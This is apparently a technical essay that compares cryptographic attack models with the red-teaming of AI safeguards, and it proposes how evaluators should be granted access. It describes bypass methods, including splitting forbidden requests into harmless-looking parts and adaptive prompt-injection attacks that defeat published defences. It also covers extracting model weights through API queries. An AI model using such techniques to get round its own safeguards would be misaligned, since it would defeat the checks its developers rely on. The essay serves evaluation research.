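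Chosen-ciphertext access has no close counterpart, because a language model has no decryption step. Many prompts can lead to the same answer, and no key recovers the prompt from the answer. The closest equivalent is to let evaluators submit text they wrote themselves to the output classifier and see whether it passes. This resembles the format check in Bleichenbacher's attack on SSL, because evaluators learn one bit about each text they submit.

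Message authentication codes are a better match. These are short tags that a sender computes from a message and a key shared with the receiver. Only someone with the key can check a tag, so some attack models also give the attacker verification queries, as *Unclonability and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2022) records. The attacker submits a message with a tag and learns whether the tag is valid. Similarly, an evaluator with direct access to an output classifier can try different wordings of the same dangerous text until one passes, without querying the model.

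### Safeguard testing as forgery

Testing safeguards is more like forging a signature than decrypting a message. An attacker on a cipher recovers a message that someone has already written, while a forger or a safeguard tester tries to produce something that the system should never let through. One harmful answer on any subject resembles an existential forgery, a harmful answer to a request chosen in advance resembles a selective forgery, and a method that works on every request resembles a universal forgery.

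The original version of RSA shows how the first two differ. With n = 33 and e = 3, a number s is a valid signature on the message m if s³ leaves remainder m after division by 33. An attacker who picks s = 5 gets 125, which leaves remainder 26, so 5 is a valid signature on 26. But the attacker did not choose that message. An evaluator who sends thousands of random prompts and keeps whatever harmful answer turns up does much the same thing.

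Suppose the attacker wants a signature on 6. They ask the signer to sign 2 and 3, and receive 29 and 9. The product of two RSA signatures is a signature on the product of the messages, so the attacker multiplies 29 by 9 to get 261, which is 30 modulo 33. That gives them a valid signature on 6, a number the signer never saw. A safeguard tester can try something similar by splitting a forbidden request into questions that look harmless and combining the answers. Each answer might pass inspection, so a test that judges answers one at a time would miss the attack.

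The definitions of forgery also suggest that an evaluator who claims the equivalent of a selective forgery in a safeguard test should have to name the target before the attack. Otherwise, a harmful answer obtained by luck could pass as a planned one.

A universal method is harder to check, because no finite test can try every request. Some later definitions of universal forgery avoid this problem by giving the attacker a random message as a challenge, according to *Unclonability and Quantum Cryptanalysis*. A developer could similarly wait until the evaluator has handed over the method, and then test it on requests drawn at random from a list the evaluator has not seen. If the method succeeds on 50 out of 50, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it works on at least 94 percent of the list.

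How serious a single success is depends on which requests are forbidden. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a signature scheme may allow existential forgery over a large set of messages but not over a small part of it. Similarly, one harmful answer may matter very little if the forbidden requests range from rude jokes to nerve agents, but it may be enough to fail the system if they cover only nerve agents.

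Some harmful outputs shouldn't count as wins for the red-teamer, just as a signature obtained from the real signer doesn't count as a forgery. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues give the close parallel of an attacker who asks a model to repeat a harmful text. The output is harmful, but the attacker has not found a meaningful new weakness.

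The comparison with signatures works better if the safeguard is treated as the person who checks them, because in a safeguard test the harmful answer usually comes straight from the system under attack, and the signature rule would never count that as a forgery. The safeguard should let legitimate requests through and stop forbidden ones, and the tester forges a forbidden request that passes as legitimate. But a valid signature is by definition one that the checking algorithm accepts, whereas a safeguard can make mistakes, which the test is meant to find. Someone else therefore has to decide whether the answer was harmful.

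### Judging whether an answer is harmful

A program can check a signature, and in CryptanalysisBench Fluri and colleagues could also use a program to judge each attack. No such program exists for harmful answers. As Rando and colleagues point out, language models produce free-form text, and whether a text is harmful is partly a matter of opinion.

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues describe several problems with this. Many such judges count any response other than a refusal as a success, even if the content is harmless. An attack may also fool the judge as well as the model under test. A developer could even build the same judge into the safeguard and block everything it flags, so the system would get a perfect score by definition. Human judges are limited too, since a non-expert can't easily tell whether instructions for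 building a bomb would work.

A jailbreak is an input that gets round a model's safety training. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) define the judge as a function J that takes the model's answer and the original request, and returns 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 otherwise. They observe that a perfect J would solve the jailbreak problem. A developer could run it on every answer and withhold those that score 1. So as long as safeguards need testing, the judge will probably make mistakes.

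Even a low error rate in the judge matters when one success is enough to win. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, and the system never produces a harmful one. Over 500 queries, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. If a second judge with the same error rate has to confirm each alarm, and the two make their mistakes independently, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Two language models trained on similar text are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so a human expert is a better second judge. Interactive querying makes false alarms more likely, because the evaluator will keep refining prompts whose answers the judge flags, including those it flags by mistake.

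Rando and colleagues recommend that research aimed at scientific understanding stick to narrower problems with formal definitions. A tester could, for example, have the safeguard protect a random password instead of dangerous knowledge and use a program to check whether the password leaks. The verdict would then be as reliable as a signature check, but it wouldn't establish whether a system that protects passwords also withholds bomb-making instructions.

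### Earlier uses of the comparison

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) classify attackers on neural networks by goal and by access. The attacker with the most access knows the training data and the entire network, and the two with the least know neither. One of these two, the "oracle" attacker, can submit inputs and see how the network classifies them, which they explicitly compare to a chosen-plaintext attack. This attacker can alter an input slightly, see how the output changes and adapt, as in differential cryptanalysis. The other, the "samples" attacker, has pairs of inputs and outputs but can't alter the inputs, which they compare to a known-plaintext attack. They expect such pairs to be useful only in very large quantities. They also suggest subdividing oracle attackers by the number or rate of queries, which is in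 effect a query budget.

The comparison takes up only a few sentences, and the experiments don't test it. The attack that Papernot and colleagues demonstrate needs the network's architecture and weights. It made a digit-reading network give the wrong answer they wanted 97 percent of the time, while changing about 4 percent of each image's features. Success was easy to judge because the network can only answer with one of a fixed set of labels.

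Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, go much further and define a full security game for AI systems. Their system first learns from data and then answers prompts. Along with each prompt it receives a context, which may include the system prompt, stored documents and the output of software tools. Four flags set what the attacker can do:

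- see_model: see the trained model, including its weights.
- inject_learn: alter the data that the model learns from.
- inject_infer: choose the context in which the model answers.
- black_box: query the trained model before making the final attempt.

The challenger trains the model in one or more rounds, and an attacker with inject_learn can alter the training data in each round. The attacker then studies the model as far as the other flags allow and submits a final prompt, with a context if inject_infer is on. A predicate φ (a yes-or-no test) determines whether the model's answer is acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless. If it is not, the attacker wins, unless a second predicate ψ marks the win as trivial. For example, an attacker who trained the model to say that elephants can fly gets no credit when the model says so.

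AI systems also give bad answers when nobody is attacking them, so Villa and colleagues subtract the ordinary failure rate. If the system gives acceptable answers with probability p in the absence of an attacker, then

advantage = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the baseline is 0.05, so an attacker who wins 60 percent of games has an advantage of 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. This baseline has to be measured, unlike the one-half baseline of the indistinguishability game.

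The flags correspond easily to an evaluator's permissions. Ordinary API access is black_box, control of the system prompt adds inject_infer, the weights add see_model, and permission to fine-tune is a form of inject_learn. However, each flag is either on or off, so the game does not distinguish 500 queries from 5 million, or a fixed batch from a conversation. Villa and colleagues also leave out grey-box access, so the game does not cover access to log-probabilities. They say that φ is not implementable, which means that the game defines a win but includes no way to check for one.

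None of these researchers turned the attack models into levels of access for external evaluators, and nobody else appears to have published such a scheme. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by the stage of development and deployment at which they occur. Charnock and colleagues start from three aspects of access, and Hurel and colleagues' framework for RUSI, a British security think tank, uses a matrix of access and risk. Applying the grades of forgery to jailbreak testing also seems to be new, although people already speak of "universal jailbreaks".

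### A safeguard test written as a game

A safeguard test can have the standard parts of a security game. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, lists these as a challenger, an attacker's queries and a winning condition. The parties have to agree on four settings. The example here tests for selective forgery with interactive querying.

- The system S is one version of a chat model with its system prompt, its input and output classifiers, and its sampling settings. The developer changes nothing until the test is over.
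- The query budget q is 2,000 prompts.
- The feedback type F is the text that an ordinary user would see. The evaluator gets no log-probabilities and no sign of which component blocked a request.
- The winning condition W is that the evaluator's final prompt draws harmful answers to a named request at least 10 percentage points more often than the plain request does.

The game then runs as follows:

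1. The evaluator and the developer agree on a forbidden request r, such as a recipe for a particular nerve agent, and write down what a harmful answer would have to contain.
2. The evaluator sends a prompt, reads the feedback, chooses the next prompt and continues until the budget runs out.
3. The evaluator submits one final prompt, x*.
4. The challenger sends x* to S 100 times, each in a fresh conversation, and does the same with r in plain words.
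5. Two experts mark the answers without knowing which prompt produced them. An answer counts as harmful only if both agree, and anything that the evaluator supplied in x* does not count.
6. The challenger compares the two rates and applies W.

Suppose x* draws a harmful answer 31 times and r does so twice. The evaluator's advantage is 0.31 − 0.02 = 0.29, which is above the 10-point threshold, so the evaluator wins. That threshold is debatable. An evaluator whose prompt works 3 percent of the time would lose this game, yet an attacker who can send the same prompt 100 times has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A developer worried about attackers who retry should set a lower threshold and run more trials.

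Changing any of the settings produces a different game. If the evaluator has to submit all 2,000 prompts at the start, the attack is no longer adaptive. If the feedback reveals which classifier blocked a request, F gives the evaluator more information. The two hypothetical evaluators were therefore playing different games, even though both had "black-box" access.

Boreiko and colleagues' experiments show how much one setting can matter. Their attacker sends a single message, can't remove the system prompt or write the start of the model's answer, and has to get past a filter that blocks text with very unusual pairs of neighbouring tokens but lets through 99.9 percent of natural text. Against Llama2-7b, an older open model from Meta, the strongest attack succeeded on 82 percent of requests without the filter and 63 percent with it, even after Boreiko and colleagues had adapted the attack to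 the filter. Against the newer Llama3.1-8b, the figures were 97 and 96 percent. Leaving the filter out of a report would therefore mislead readers about Llama2-7b but hardly matter for Llama3.1-8b.

If the evaluator wins and the experts have judged correctly, the safeguard has a weakness. If the evaluator loses, the result is weaker evidence of security than a security proof for a cipher, which covers every efficient attacker as long as some mathematical problem is hard. A safeguard test involves only one evaluator, and a more skilful one might have won with the same 2,000 queries. A report of a loss should therefore describe the evaluator's methods as well as the four settings.

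## Fixed prompts, adaptive prompts and what each answer reveals

How much an evaluator learns from a given number of queries depends on two linked factors: whether the evaluator may adapt each prompt to earlier answers, and how much each answer reveals. Suppose a filter blocks every message longer than some secret length between 1 and 1,024 words. An evaluator who must submit a fixed list needs 1,023 messages to find that length for certain. An evaluator who sees each verdict before writing the next message needs only ten, because each message can test the middle of the remaining range and rule out half of it.

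Suppose the secret is a four-digit code, and the system answers "wrong" until the guess is right. Seeing the answers doesn't help the evaluator, who knows that every answer before the last will be "wrong" and could write out all the guesses beforehand. If the system also marked which digits were correct, ten guesses would always be enough. Permission to adapt therefore helps little against a model whose refusals are all identical, and more against one whose refusals vary with the prompt.

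### Twelve defences retested

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), the largest comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks on language models, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email, to turn it against its user. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

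| Kind of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

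The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each designer's own benchmark and picked whichever attack looked most promising. Three defences, however, have both fixed and adaptive results on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, which tests AI agents that use software tools. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the designers of MetaSecAlign had reported 2 percent. Adaptive attacks raised all three figures to 95 percent or more. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge don't explain the difference.

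They also ran a public contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people attempted 40 challenges, which combined various defences, models and tasks. Contestants submitted one text at a time, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and learned whether the attack had worked. Together they beat every challenge. On a subset of scenarios attempted by both humans and an automated search, the search succeeded in 69 percent and the humans in all of them. This compares one program with a crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical contestant would have outperformed the search.

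These results are for research defences on models of the time, such as Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they do not give the failure rate of a commercial safeguard in late 2026. But they show that a defence can limit a fixed list of attacks to a 1 or 2 percent success rate and still fail almost every time against an attacker who adapts their prompts.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Cryptographers call an attacker adaptive only if the attacker reacts to earlier answers. Nasr and colleagues use the word more broadly, for an attacker who changes strategy to suit the defence. Such an attacker would count as "directed" in Goldwasser and colleagues' 1988 list. The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' work usually adapted to both the defence and earlier answers.

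A standard test set is neither tailored to the target model nor adapted to its answers, so it corresponds to a generic chosen-message attack. It is even weaker in one respect, because developers often know the public test sets and may train on similar prompts, whereas a signer in the 1988 scheme does not prepare for the attacker's list. Nasr and colleagues warn that a defence can overfit to these examples, learning to stop the listed attacks but not others like them.

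The results for MELON help separate the effect of learning from earlier attempts from the effect of knowing the defence's design. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden instruction and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. An attacker who knew nothing about this check but could react to earlier results succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for an attacker who knew the full design. In this case at least, most of the success did not depend on knowing how the defence worked. An evaluator who gets interactive queries but no documentation can still find a great deal, though a failed attack by that evaluator is weaker evidence that the safeguard works.

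The study doesn't test an attacker who knows the defence but must submit every prompt in advance. The adaptive attackers also made many more attempts than the fixed lists contain, so the jump from 1 percent to 95 percent reflects the combined effect of feedback, knowledge and the number of attempts. To isolate the value of feedback, a developer could give two equally skilled teams the same documentation and 2,000 queries each, and let only one team see answers along the way.

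### How much computing power to allow

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a large amount of computing power. Real attackers have budgets, so this assumption could make a useful safeguard look worthless. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that attackers who face no constraints can usually get past any defence, so they are better for checking that a test works than for representing a realistic threat. Schwinn and colleagues would include computing effort in the definition of an attacker's capability. Rando and colleagues record the view that layers of protection might be secure enough even if they only lower the odds of an attack.

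Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that security can rest on the amount of computation an attack needs, as it does in cryptography, but say that amount has to be far beyond what current technology can deliver. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not meet that standard. The comparison with ciphers supports them, because adding ten bits to a key multiplies the work of trying every key by 1,024 and adds almost none for the user. Nobody has found a similar way to make a safeguard a thousand times harder to defeat.

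Some attacks also used relatively few queries. In the tests that used reinforcement learning, the attacking model had 32 sessions of five attempts for each target, or 160 queries. GCG, an older automated method, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000. Training the attacking model takes further computing power, and Nasr and colleagues started from a private model with no safety training, which many attackers would not have. But the contestants beat every challenge without needing a computing cluster.

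The reply is convincing on whether a safeguard can be relied on to stop a determined attacker, but it does not address how many attackers a safeguard will put off. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attempts, and they leave the resources that strong attacks require to later research. An evaluator can address both questions by recording the number of queries and the computing time that each successful attack took. The safeguard has failed whether an attack takes 20 queries or 200,000, but a developer can do more to catch the attacker who needs 200,000, for example with rate limits and account bans.

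### From a label to the raw output

What an answer discloses matters just as much in model extraction, the copying of a network through queries, which cryptanalysts treat as an attack on a cipher. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, list five types of feedback, following an earlier classification by Jagielski and colleagues. Take a network that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and foxes, and suppose that its raw outputs for one picture are 2, 1 and −1. The attacker might see:

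1. **The label:** "cat".
2. **The label and its score:** "cat", 0.705.
3. **The top few scores:** cat 0.705, dog 0.259.
4. **All the scores:** cat 0.705, dog 0.259, fox 0.035.
5. **The raw outputs:** 2, 1 and −1.

The last two differ because converting to probabilities loses some information. Raw outputs of 7, 6 and 4 would give the same three probabilities. Chen and colleagues compare the raw output to a complete ciphertext and the other four types to partial information about one. A language model that returns only text is close to the first type, although it usually draws each token at random instead of always choosing the most likely one.

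Carlini and colleagues' 2020 attack copied a digit-reading network with about 3 million queries. It needs the network's raw output because it measures very small changes in that output as the input changes, and these changes usually don't alter the label. Carlini's team and the developers of similar attacks therefore regarded returning only the label as a defence.

Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that returning only labels doesn't fully protect a network's weights. Suppose an attacker has one picture that the network labels "cat" and another that it labels "dog". Somewhere on the line between them, the label changes. The attacker tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Each label gives only one bit, but 47 queries locate the boundary to within one part in 100 trillion. From the position and slope of many such boundaries, the attacker can calculate the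 weights, up to an overall scale that labels alone can't determine.

Chen and colleagues' label-only attack took about 90 million queries on a network of about 100,000 parameters, 30 times as many as Carlini and colleagues had used on a network with a similar number of parameters. The real gap is larger, because Chen and colleagues' network had random weights and only 4 hidden units, while the earlier network was trained and had 128. The number of queries the label-only attack needs roughly doubles with each extra hidden unit, so it could not have copied a network with 128.

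*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes an attack from 2025 that removed the exponential growth. Its running time grows only polynomially, but one of its steps was so demanding that its developers had tested it on trained networks only by looking inside them. Ito and colleagues replaced that step with a calculation on data the attacker has already collected. They then copied trained image classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, using labels alone. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98 percent of 100,000 random inputs. This is the first full extraction of trained deep networks from labels, although the networks are tiny by commercial standards.

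Hiding other information has not been a reliable defence either. Most of these attacks assume the attacker knows the network's architecture, such as the number and type of its layers. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Its attack recovered the architecture of every network tested, both from raw outputs and from labels, with only a few extra queries.

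Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that rounding the outputs hides the tiny differences the 2020 attack measures, but that attackers can measure over larger intervals instead. Their main subject is TraintoDefend, the first defence designed specifically against these attacks. It trains units to have similar weights so that an attacker can't easily tell them apart. Its designers reported that existing attacks failed within 48 hours. Wu and colleagues changed how the attacker decides which measurements belong to the same unit. On six small networks, this raised recovery of the protected layer from 0 to 100 percent without any new kind of access. As with the twelve language-model defences, the first tests of TraintoDefend had used attacks that predated it.

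### Extracting part of a commercial model

None of these methods can copy a modern language model. Such a model takes tokens as input, so an attacker can't change the input by tiny amounts, and it contains components that the attacks do not handle. Researchers are working on those components separately. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) addresses one type of layer, assuming the attacker can choose its numerical inputs, which an API user cannot do. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) covers attention in a simplified setting with no immediate practical implications.

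In early 2024, an attacker could copy the last layer of some commercial models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes an attack that relies on how this layer turns a fairly short list of numbers into a much longer list of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The length of the short list is the model's hidden dimension, which many developers keep secret.

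A miniature model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2 shows how the logits reveal it. Suppose that three prompts produce these logits:

- first prompt: (1, 0, 1, 2)
- second prompt: (0, 1, 1, −1)
- third prompt: (2, 3, 5, 1)

The third list is twice the first plus three times the second. Every further prompt also gives a combination of the first two, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden dimension is 2. With a real model, the attacker collects lists of logits for thousands of prompts and counts how many of the lists are linearly independent. The attacker can also recover the weights of the last layer from the same data, up to a transformation that the attacker cannot determine.

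Commercial APIs did not return logits, but OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a "logit bias", a number that makes a chosen token more or less likely. With a large enough bias, an attacker could push any token into the top five, read its log-probability, and correct for the bias. Each query covered four new tokens, plus a fifth as a fixed point of comparison, so repeated queries eventually gave the attacker the whole list of logits.

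Carlini and colleagues worked out how the number of queries needed would change if the API returned less information. The attacker can use a logit bias in all three cases below, but in the second the bias can take only two values.

| What the API returns | Queries per logit | Accuracy of the recovered logits |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the top five tokens | 0.25 | 23 bits |
| Log-probability of the top token | 1.0 | 6 bits |
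| No log-probabilities | 3.7 | 18 bits |

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering one complete list of logits would take 25,000 queries with the top five log-probabilities and 370,000 with none. Withholding log-probabilities therefore multiplied the number of queries by about 15 but did not stop the attack. The query count doesn't capture all the work, because accuracy falls in the middle row and an attacker who needs more precise values has to repeat the measurements.

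In practice the attack was cheap. Finding the hidden dimensions of OpenAI's small models ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048) cost $1 and $2, and copying their last layers cost $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5, Carlini and colleagues found the hidden dimension for $200 and $800, and estimated that copying the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed the results.

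The researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes how the providers responded after the researchers notified them in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, both by limiting queries that combine log-probabilities with a logit bias. This made the attack more expensive but still possible. The attack did not work on Anthropic's API, which had never offered a logit bias. The researchers thought the attack probably could not be extended to a whole model, because it relies on the last layer being purely linear.

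The 2024 attack now matters mainly as an example of how providers decide what an answer should disclose. In September 2026, Ito and colleagues wrote that users usually don't see logits. Providers have good reason to limit what anonymous customers can read, but the same limits keep log-probabilities from evaluators, who have a legitimate use for them. The 2024 results suggest a compromise. All the attacks need a logit bias, so a developer can give an evaluator the log-probabilities of the top five tokens and leave the logit bias switched off.

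### Reading a probability instead of waiting for it

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model will give one particular forbidden answer, such as a password that its system prompt tells it to protect. The answer is four tokens long. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.02, and then, once the earlier tokens are in place, gives the other three 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. As Schwinn and colleagues set out, the probability of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities:

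P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}),

where x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer. Here the product is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

An evaluator who sees only text has to send the prompt repeatedly and count how often the password appears. The chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 percent after 1,000 attempts and 95 percent after about 3,000. Measuring the rate takes more attempts. In 10,000 attempts the password should appear about 10 times, give or take about 3, and reducing that uncertainty to a tenth of the true rate takes about 100,000 attempts. An evaluator who can read log-probabilities submits the prompt and the password together, adds up four log-probabilities, and gets the logarithm of 0.001 from a single query.

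The difference in the number of queries grows as the answer gets rarer. If the password appears in 1 in a million answers, the evaluator who can query freely would have about a 1 in 13 chance of never seeing it after a month at one query a second, while the other evaluator would still need one query. Rare answers matter for a popular product because if users sent the same prompt ten million times, they would get this answer about ten times.

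Log-probabilities also make adaptive attacks more efficient. Suppose a change of wording raises the probability of the password from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who reads a few sampled answers will see the same refusals as before and may abandon the idea. With log-probabilities, they can see that the password has become a thousand times more likely and keep going. Nasr and colleagues used similar feedback against the detectors. Their automated attacker saw the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. They did not repeat those attacks without the score, so their results don't show how much it helped.

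To read the probability of a chosen text, an evaluator needs an API that returns log-probabilities for tokens the evaluator supplies, not only for those the model generates. OpenAI once allowed this, but Carlini and colleagues report that the company removed the option in 2023. The log-probabilities of the top five generated tokens are a poor substitute, because a token with a probability of 0.02 may not be among them.

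This permission would again let evaluators extract the last layer, by scoring every token in turn. But finding a hidden dimension of 2,048 requires the logits of more than 2,048 tokens for each of more than 2,048 prompts, or roughly 4.2 million queries if each query scores one text. A developer could allow an evaluator 10,000 scored texts, which is plenty for most tests but far too few for extraction.

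This method measures the probability of one specified text, which is only a lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to word a dangerous recipe, and the model gives each a probability of 1 in 10 million. Together they have a probability of 1 in 1,000, so an evaluator who samples 3,000 answers has a 95 percent chance of seeing the recipe in some form. If the evaluator instead reads the probability of a single wording, they may conclude that the model is safe. Scoring the opening words of a compliant answer covers more wordings at once, but a model may begin by agreeing and then refuse, or give a recipe that doesn't work.

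The calculation also leaves out parts of the deployed system, such as an output classifier that might block the password every time. If the model writes a chain of thought first, the probability of the answer depends on that chain. To measure it, the evaluator has to sample many chains, score the password after each one, and average the probabilities. This still takes fewer samples than counting how often the password appears if most chains give it a similar small probability. If the model reveals the password only after one unusual line of reasoning, the evaluator has to keep sampling until that reasoning appears, and log-probabilities save very little work.

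## Related-key attacks and access to variants of a model

If a model keeps refusing, red-teamers may never learn what it can do by sending more queries, but they often can by testing a second version trained without refusals. The closest analogue in cryptanalysis is the related-key attack, in which the attacker uses one cipher under several related keys.

### One cipher under several keys

Ciphers such as DES scramble data in a series of similar rounds, each with its own round key derived from the main key. In *New Types of Cryptanalytic Attacks Using Related Keys* (1993), Biham showed that this derivation can be regular enough to make a cipher vulnerable. In LOKI89, for example, which has 16 rounds, the same rule produces each round key from the earlier ones. Any key K therefore has another key K* whose first round key is K's second, whose second is K's third, and so on.

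The attacker collects messages encrypted under both keys without knowing either. Given enough messages, the state of one encrypted under K after a single round will match the starting point of one encrypted under K*. The two encryptions then go through identical steps, one round apart. The attacker can spot the pair because half of one ciphertext matches half of the other, and then has only one round to analyse instead of 16. Biham's attack took a few seconds on a personal computer, and extra rounds would not have stopped it. DES is immune because its rule for deriving round keys varies slightly between rounds.

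### Relations that would break any cipher

*A Theoretical Treatment of Related-Key Attacks* (Bellare and Kohno, 2003) gives a general definition of these attacks. The attacker sends the oracle a plaintext x and a rule φ for changing the key, and receives E(φ(K), x), the encryption of x under the changed key. The attacker must then distinguish the real cipher from an idealised one that scrambles messages independently at random under every key. The definition includes a list of permitted rules, because a cipher can be secure for one list and insecure for another.

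Without such a list, no cipher would be secure. If the attacker may use a rule that replaces every key with 0, they can encrypt the same plaintext under 0 themselves and recognise the real cipher after one query. A less obvious danger comes from combining two ordinary kinds of rule, adding a number to the key and flipping chosen bits of it. Suppose the secret key is 0110, or 6 in binary. The attacker has one plaintext encrypted under the following changed keys:

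| Bit tested | Key after adding the bit's value | Key after flipping the bit | Ciphertexts | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (value 1) | 6 + 1 = 7 | 7 | Same | 0 |
| Second (value 2) | 6 + 2 = 8 | 4 | Different | 1 |
| Third (value 4) | 6 + 4 = 10 | 2 | Different | 1 |

Adding and flipping have the same effect when the bit is 0, but when it is 1 the addition carries into the next bit. The attacker now knows that the key ends in 110, so it must be 0110 or 1110. One more query under the unchanged key shows which it is. The same method recovers a 256-bit key in 511 queries, unless two different keys happen to give the same ciphertext, which is rare.

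As Bellare and Kohno point out, this attack exploits the permitted rules, not any property of the cipher. They also prove that an ideal cipher resists attacks that use only one of the two kinds of rule. An attacker who uses r changed keys and tries r′ keys of their own has an advantage of at most rr′/2ᵏ, where k is the key length in bits. A related-key attack is therefore evidence against a particular cipher only if the permitted rules would not break every cipher. Bellare and Kohno left open whether anyone could build functions that provably resist useful families of these attacks under standard assumptions. Bellare and Cash built such functions in *Pseudorandom Functions and Permutations Provably Secure Against Related-Key Attacks* (2010).

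### Why cryptographers disagreed about AES-256

AES, the successor to DES, has been a US standard since 2001 and protects most web traffic, in versions with 128-, 192- and 256-bit keys. *Related-Key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256* (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2009) presents a theoretical break of the 256-bit version that uses four related keys and about 2^99.5 encryptions. A small difference between two plaintexts normally spreads until it affects the whole block. In this attack, differences between the keys repeatedly cancel it before it can spread.

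*Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021) lists the best attacks on AES-256 in ordinary use, with one random key, as taking about 2²⁵⁴ steps, which is hardly better than trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys. A related-key attack, however, breaks AES-256 in fewer steps than it takes to try every AES-128 key. The attack does not extend to AES-128 itself.

In *Another New AES Attack*, the security expert Bruce Schneier took this kind of result as a warning. He was responding to a follow-up attack that broke 10 of AES-256's 14 rounds in about 2⁴⁵ steps, few enough to be practical. He saw no reason to panic, but recommended doubling the number of rounds in AES-256 and using AES-128 for new applications. Biryukov and Khovratovich gave the usual reason for assuming a strong attacker, which is that a cipher should be safe wherever people use it. They also noted that the designers of AES had listed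 resistance to related-key attacks as a goal.

The designers of AES, Daemen and Rijmen, objected in *On the Related-Key Attacks Against AES* (2012) that the attack needs complicated relations between round keys inside the cipher. They described a natural set of rules that would permit the attack, and showed that under the same rules an attacker could recover 160 bits of key material from any cipher in about 500 queries. They could repair the rules only by tailoring them to the attack, a fix they called contrived. Rijmen had already posted *Practical-Titled Attack on AES-128 Using Chosen-Text Relations* (2010), which the cryptographer Jonathan Katz read as a joke about unrealistic attack models.

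The disagreement is largely about how people will use the cipher. Anyone who generates keys at random avoids the attack, and Mouha considers all three key sizes secure. But designers also use AES-like ciphers to build hash functions, which condense a message into a short fingerprint. Mazelet and Naya-Plasencia (2026) explain in *Improved Related-Key Attacks on AES-192* that the message often takes the place of the key in these designs, so an attacker can create related keys by choosing messages. They list an attack on AES-256 that needs only about 2⁹² steps, but also more than 100,000 related keys.

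The objection that related-key attacks are contrived applies less to AI testing, because developers routinely produce related versions of a model during training. An evaluator can use these versions if the developer agrees to share them.

### What each variant can show

| Variant | Difference from the deployed system | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Saved at an earlier point in training | When did a capability or behaviour appear? |
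| Base model | No training as an assistant | Did a behaviour come from the initial training on text, or later? |
| Helpful-only model | No training to refuse harmful requests | Does a refusal hide a capability? |
| Classifiers disabled | Same model without the filters | Did the model or a filter stop the request? |
| Version fine-tuned by the evaluator | Further training on examples the evaluator chose | Can a little training bring out a hidden capability? |

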